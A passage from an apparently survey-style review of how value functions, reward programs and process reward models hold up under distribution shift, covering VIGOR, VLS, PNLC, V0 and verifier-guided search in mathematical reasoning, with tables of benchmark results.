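where z_t may come from a blended image, but z′_{t+1} comes from the next image without a photograph. VIGOR applies this loss at every step of a short imagined route, so predictions that start from a blended image have to match the ordinary future. The encoder loss pulls together the latent states of the blended and unblended versions of the same frame.

This is a form of state abstraction, and the Q-network doesn't have to extrapolate if the encoder has already removed the difference.

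Park and colleagues trained agents on clean images and tested them with new colours, lighting, camera positions and moving backgrounds. They used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, another set of simulated environments. The table gives average returns at each difficulty on two tasks from each suite, with and without the two losses.

| Version | Control Suite, easy | Control Suite, hard | Robosuite, easy | Robosuite, hard | Robosuite, extreme |
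|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 864 | 781 | 332 | 237 | 146 |
| No encoder loss | 827 | 714 | 312 | 194 | 128 |
| No dynamics loss | 816 | 652 | 129 | 109 | 96 |
| Neither loss | 731 | 522 | 74 | 83 | 80 |

The dynamics loss mattered most on the robot arms, where removing it cut the return at the easy level by more than half. Even with the full method, the return at the extreme level was less than half the return at the easy level.

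Across all tasks and difficulty levels, VIGOR averaged 778 on the Control Suite, compared with 752 for SRM, the best rival, and 599 for plain TD-MPC2. On Robosuite, VIGOR averaged 132, SRM 92 and TD-MPC2 40. Most rivals' scores, adjusted for differences between tasks, fell to near zero at Robosuite's hard and extreme levels. Averaged over all levels, TD-MPC2 scored less than 2 on three of the four Robosuite tasks.

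VIGOR's lead on Robosuite is less consistent across tasks than its average suggests. It scored 333 on putting a peg in a hole, but only 35 on lifting a cube and 16 on fitting a nut over a peg. It beat SRM by 44% on the plain average but by 16% on the interquartile mean, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

The two losses also helped DreamerV3, a different kind of world model. Its average score rose from 635 to 768 on the Control Suite and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite, although its lifting score fell from 24 to 13.

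The alterations made to training images evidently need to resemble the changes met in use, although Park and colleagues attribute VIGOR's robustness to consistent latent states and not to the particular kind of alteration. Three kinds gave good overall results, but performance on video backgrounds dropped sharply when they replaced the photographs with random filters that mostly change colours. SimGRL, a rival that also blends in other images, did better than VIGOR on the hardest video backgrounds.

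Rotating the camera was a harder test, and no method controlled the simulated bodies reliably from rotated views. Rotation changes the apparent shapes of objects and the angles between them, which none of VIGOR's alterations imitate. All these scores measure returns, so they don't show how much of the drop in performance came from the value estimates and how much from the rest of the system.

### Writing a new reward for each scene

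*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) guides a frozen policy without a trained critic. Instead of a learned value function, it uses a reward function that a vision-language model writes for the new scene.

VLS identifies the relevant objects in the camera image and uses depth measurements to place a few key points on them in three dimensions. The vision-language model then divides the task into stages and writes a short program for each one. Each program uses the key points to score a proposed sequence of actions. For "put the orange on the red plate", the score for the last stage might rise as the planned path brings the orange closer to the plate. If somebody moves the plate, the same program uses its new position.

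The policy has to be a diffusion model, like the one in BREEZE, or a similar generative model. At each step from noise to actions, VLS applies gradient guidance, with the program's score in place of Q. It also works on several proposals at once. Early on, it pushes them apart to keep them varied, and later it copies the high-scoring ones and drops the others.

The program scores only a short stretch of action, so it is closer to a reward than to a value function. The division into stages has to account for progress over the whole task. A simple distance formula could also have the same flaw as the maze critics and draw the arm towards an obstacle, unless the program includes a term for avoiding it.

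Liu and colleagues tested VLS on LIBERO-PRO, which alters a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. One version changes the instruction and goal, and the other moves the objects. The table gives success rates in per cent for the frozen policy π0.5, with and without VLS.

| Task group | New goal, policy alone | New goal, with VLS | New positions, policy alone | New positions, with VLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
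| Goal | 12.0 | 33.5 | 29.0 | 38.0 |
| Spatial | 48.5 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Object | 10.5 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| Long | 21.5 | 25.5 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Average | 23.1 | 38.5 | 24.3 | 35.1 |

Overall success rose from 23.7% to 36.8%. Most of the gain came from the Object and Goal groups. Long tasks improved by only 4 to 5 percentage points, and most attempts still failed.

The results were much better on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, where VLS succeeded 94% of the time with movable cubes and 87% with drawers, doors, buttons and switches. The frozen policy's success rates were about 13% and 9%. Success fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the gradient guidance, but much less when they removed the copying of good proposals or the early push for variety.

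VLS also beat two earlier guidance methods on CALVIN, by 15 to 25 percentage points according to one part of the paper and by up to 31 according to another. Neither method uses a trained value function, so the comparison doesn't show that a newly written reward works better than a critic that has to extrapolate.

On a real arm, Liu and colleagues replaced a banana with a mug that the policy had not been trained to handle. The policy scored 0% alone and 40% with VLS over 20 trials. Grasping the right object earned half credit, so the 40% may include attempts in which the robot did not finish the task.

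VLS relies on the frozen policy already being able to make the necessary movements, because guidance can redirect a skill but not teach one. It also needs a depth camera, correct identification of the objects and a sensible program from the vision-language model. Guidance takes time at every decision, and working on more proposals at once raised the success rate but made the robot slower to act.

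## New subject matter: value functions for language models

For a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, such as a conversation or a half-finished proof, and the action is the next piece of text. People can word the same request in countless ways, so almost every input to the value function is new in some respect. A change of subject is a larger shift, as when a value function trained on mathematics is used to score answers about history.

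### Scoring the plan instead of the words

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) handles variety in wording by scoring an agent's plan instead of its exact words. Its method, Planning with a Natural Language Critic (PNLC), guides a large language model without changing its weights. At each turn, the model writes a thought, such as "I should talk about what the charity has achieved", and then the message itself. The critic receives only the thought, which is an abstraction over actions because many different messages can carry out the same plan.

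The critic is a goal-conditioned value function Q(s, a, g), where a is the thought and g describes a possible later situation. Hong and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of three tasks, using recordings of fairly weak agents built on GPT-3.5:

- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. The researchers had about 12,000 descriptions and held out 100 for testing.
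- In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, the agent plays Merlin, who knows which players are evil but must not reveal that he knows. Merlin won 21% of the 2,500 recorded games.
- In the persuasion task, the agent asks a sceptical donor, simulated by GPT-3.5, to give up to $2 to charity. The average donation in 2,500 recorded conversations was $0.21.

Each training example contains a state, a thought, the next state and a goal, which is a random later state from the same recording. An inexpensive language model summarises the states and turns the summaries and thoughts into embeddings. A network with two small hidden layers learns Q from these embeddings. As in BREEZE, a separate V network keeps unrecorded thoughts out of the bootstrapped targets.

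The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the discount factor is 0.99, so Q is close to a probability for outcomes a few turns away. The training loss penalises underestimates in V four times as heavily as overestimates, which favours later thoughts that make the goal more likely. This is sensible when the goal is a good outcome, but when it is a bad one, it probably overstates the risk, because a competent agent would avoid those thoughts.

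During use, GPT-4 generates a thought and four possible outcomes, two good and two bad. The critic estimates how likely each outcome is, and GPT-4 may revise its thought in light of the estimates. In one conversation, GPT-4 planned to describe the charity's achievements to a donor who had called donations a waste of money. The critic assigned 0.11 to the donor becoming curious and 0.58 to the donor staying unconvinced. GPT-4 then changed the plan to offering financial reports and third-party endorsements. Unlike best-of-N selection, this method lets GPT-4 write a new proposal in response to the critic.

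### Results on shopping, Avalon and persuasion

The table compares PNLC with ReAct, which writes thoughts but has no critic, and with four methods that simulate 30 possible futures. Of these, LATS is a general search method, and the other three are task-specific: Agent Q for shopping, Strategist for Avalon and GDP-Zero for persuasion.

| Method | Shopping score | Avalon wins (%) | Average donation ($) |
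|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 55.1 | 21 | 0.54 |
| LATS | 74.9 | 38 | 0.78 |
| Task-specific search | 77.1 | 42 | 0.74 |
| PNLC without goals | 55.4 | 25 | 0.53 |
| PNLC without refinement | 55.6 | 28 | 0.61 |
| PNLC | 78.2 | 47 | 0.87 |

PNLC's leads over its closest rivals are small given that each task had only 100 test runs. In Avalon, for example, a gap of five wins could easily be chance. Its advantage in speed is clearer. PNLC took 5 seconds per decision in the shop and 6 in Avalon, compared with 46 for Agent Q and 62 for Strategist. When the search methods simulated only five futures, which took about as long as PNLC, they scored much lower. Agent Q also used a different underlying model, Mixtral-7B, which is much smaller than GPT-4.

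Without goals, the critic gives a single estimate of the chance of success, and the shopping score falls from 78.2 to 55.4, almost the same as with no critic. A single number apparently doesn't help GPT-4 rewrite its plan, though it may have been accurate. In the version without refinement, GPT-4 wrote five thoughts and picked one itself, so neither ablation tests ordinary best-of-N selection by the critic's ranking. Hong and colleagues also didn't test a version in which GPT-4 imagines the outcomes but receives no estimates, so some of PNLC's gain may come from thinking about what could go wrong. They didn't compare scoring thoughts with scoring full messages either, so the benefit of scoring thoughts is plausible but unmeasured.

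Each critic was tested only on the task it was trained on. The shopping instructions were new, and the critic judged GPT-4's thoughts after learning from those of weaker agents, but a critic trained on shopping never had to judge a conversation about charity. Hong and colleagues say their main limitation is that each task needs its own value function. They also warn that the language model has to imagine plausible outcomes, which may be risky in fields such as medical diagnosis.

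### Predicting success from past results

PNLC's critic has no input that describes the agent it guides, yet a plan that works for a strong agent may fail for a weak one. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supplies that information as a list of past results. Before a language model writes anything, V0 predicts whether it will answer a prompt correctly. V0 receives the prompt x and a context C, which normally contains 256 earlier prompts, each marked as a success or a failure for that model. If C contains many failures on geometry, V0 can predict a low chance of success on a new geometry problem.

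V0 has three parts. A frozen embedding model turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers. A small trained adapter rearranges these into about 1,000 features with consistent meanings, like the columns of a table. TabPFN, a frozen network pre-trained to predict missing labels in tables, then takes each past prompt as a row labelled with its result and the new prompt as a row without a label. It predicts the missing label in a single pass, so V0 needs no weight updates for a new model.

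Training on many policies creates a tempting shortcut. If a policy solves 80% of its prompts, V0 could predict 0.8 every time, which is right on average but doesn't identify the prompts that the policy will fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a ranking loss,

−log σ(s_i − s_j),

where s_i and s_j are V0's raw scores for a prompt that the policy solved and one that it failed, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. Adding the same amount to every score for one policy changes nothing, because it cancels in the subtraction. In their ablation, the ranking loss made a modest difference when added to an ordinary prediction loss and did poorly alone.

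The main measure is AUC, the chance that V0 scores a solved prompt above a failed one for the same policy. Random scores would give 0.5. The researchers trained three language models on mathematics, saved about 247 versions of each during training, and estimated each success rate from ten attempts. The table shows results on prompts absent from V0's training. The ordinary value model has the same architecture as the policy and must be retrained as the policy changes.

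| Policy | AUC, ordinary | AUC, V0 | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, V0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.560 | 0.710 | 0.267 | 0.139 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.512 | 0.689 | 0.474 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.527 | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.165 |

The ordinary model did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, whose squared error can't exceed 0.25. V0 did much better, but its performance also dropped on new prompts. Its AUC had been between 0.88 and 0.91 in a test that could include prompts from training, so it lost about half of its advantage over random scores.

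Zhang and colleagues also tested V0, without retraining it, on later versions of a policy, a stronger model, harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. They report that AUC stayed high and stable in every case. Because AUC depends only on ranking, this doesn't show that the predicted probabilities stayed accurate. The evidence for new subjects is also limited, since GPQA-Diamond was the only non-mathematics set in this test.

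V0 needs a long record of past results to work. Its AUC was 0.589 with 128 results in the context, 0.705 with 256 and 0.733 with 512. Somebody has to collect these results first, just as somebody has to record a new environment for Belief-FB.

V0 can help decide which model should receive a prompt or how many attempts to make at each prompt, but it can't guide a policy through a solution because it doesn't score actions. When V0 was used to distribute attempts during training, the trained model reached 50.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 44.6% when attempts were distributed using success rates from the previous pass through the data and 41.0% when every prompt got the same number.

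### Expected success and correct steps

Two kinds of critics guide a solution while the model is writing it. An outcome-supervised value model (OVM) estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) predicts whether the steps so far are correct.

A PRM and an OVM can disagree. A student who starts multiplying out a huge expression may make no mistakes for several lines and still be unlikely to finish, so a PRM should give those lines a high score and an OVM a low one. If a student who usually checks their work makes a slip, the PRM should mark the slip as wrong, but the OVM's estimate may stay high.

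Expected success also depends on which model continues the solution. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem about complex numbers in which models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters began with the same correct derivation, showing that the solutions lie on a line or a circle. The larger model then used geometry to find the shortest distance to the circle, while the smaller one switched to trigonometry and went wrong. A PRM can correctly give the derivation the same score for both models, but an OVM with no information about the model will be wrong about at least one of them.

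Researchers often use a PRM as though it estimated success. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) treat its score as the probability that some continuation reaches a correct solution, and test how well that works.

### Why more candidates can make search worse

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests both kinds of critic in beam search and compares the results with repeated sampling. In beam search, the language model writes several possible next steps, the critic scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps the best b of them. The model then writes eight continuations of each, and the process repeats until there are b complete solutions. In repeated sampling, the model writes b solutions independently, without guidance from a critic.

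The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the b. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. For each "unfamiliar" row, the researchers left that row's difficulty level out of training.

| Problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
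|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search helped with one solution and hurt with 32, although it generated far more text per finished solution. The losses from search were larger on hard problems than on easy ones. Leaving a level out of training added 6 to 9 points to the OVM's losses at 32 solutions, but only 1 to 2 points to the PRM's, which were already very large. Yu and colleagues suspect that noise in the PRM's training data contributed to its poor results.

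The critic was the main cause. In 77% to 89% of failed OVM searches, the model had written a partial solution that could still have succeeded, but the search discarded it. This happened most often when few candidates were good. Suppose one candidate can succeed and each bad candidate independently has a 5% chance of scoring higher. With 7 bad candidates, the chance that at least one outranks the good one is 30%, and with 31 it is 80%. Repeated sampling doesn't have this problem because it never discards anything.

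One remedy is to rely less on the critic. Yu and colleagues tried choosing candidates at random, giving those with higher scores better odds. On the unfamiliar Level 4 and Level 5 problems, this raised the share of selection rounds that kept a promising candidate by 10 to 12 percentage points at the better settings. At one of those settings, the scores should have had almost no effect on the choice, yet random selection still kept promising candidates more often than the critic's ranking did. The test measured individual rounds of selection, not the final answers.

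Coverage also favours repeated sampling because it leaves out the work of finding the correct solution among the 32. That work is easy when a proof checker or a program's tests can identify the solution, but not when a user wants a single answer. Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of single answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM made for it. Best-of-N selection among eight complete solutions was right 72.7% of the time, beam search at most 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search, which judges early steps by completing them, 71.2%. Neither search method was significantly worse than best-of-N, but beam search generated about 2.5 times as much text and tree search about 11 times as much.

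At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the PRM often failed to pick an available correct answer. Choosing the most common answer, without a critic, gave 71.4% accuracy. A greedy search that always took the highest-scoring step was no more accurate with 20 proposals per step (71.2%) than with 6 (71.6%).

The PRM's scores were least reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was lower on unfamiliar problem sets than on the two sets used to train the PRM, except about 30 steps from the end, where it was low for both. Best-of-N can use the more reliable final scores, while beam search has to act on the early ones. The study covers only one pair of models, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger critics or more training data would remove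 the problem.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the trouble with long solutions. When scores are noisy, partial solutions that can't succeed become more likely to score highly as the reasoning gets deeper. The paper's method, which needs no retraining, searches for candidates that still look good under the worst plausible errors in the scores. It improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. The losses with many candidates therefore depend partly on how the search uses the scores.

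### Harder problems and other subjects

A process reward model may have to score unfamiliar text even when the subject stays the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two causes: unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps. Steps can be unfamiliar because a different language model wrote them, meaning the guided policy has changed.

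ProcessBench, a test with solutions that experts labelled step by step, combines both. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that the PRM Math-Shepherd scored 47.9 on school-level problems and 24.8 on olympiad problems, while RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral scored 50.4 and 13.8.

A critic trained on easier problems can still be useful on harder ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments in which process reward models trained on easier problems were used to weight votes among complete solutions. This improved performance on harder tasks by 8% to 10% over an unweighted vote. Wrong scores do less harm in voting than in beam search, because they change a solution's weight but don't remove it.

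Training can also include harder mistakes. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained one model to write errors that would fool a PRM while the PRM learned to detect them. Across mathematical benchmarks, a model guided by the resulting PRM was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than one guided by the strongest rival PRM. On tasks unlike the training data, the gain was 5.3 points.

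A process reward model (PRM) trained on mathematics transfers better to subjects that are closer to mathematics. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, such a model also worked in physics and chemistry, but its performance declined significantly in psychology and history. Physics derivations use many of the same kinds of steps as mathematical ones, while few steps in a historical argument can be checked by calculation.

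*ToolPRMBench* (2026) tested PRMs on agents that use software tools. Many PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing averaged below 55% accuracy, while those trained on tool use did substantially better. Among the tool-use PRMs, those trained by reinforcement learning generalized better beyond their training distribution than those trained only to imitate labelled examples, which tended to overfit.
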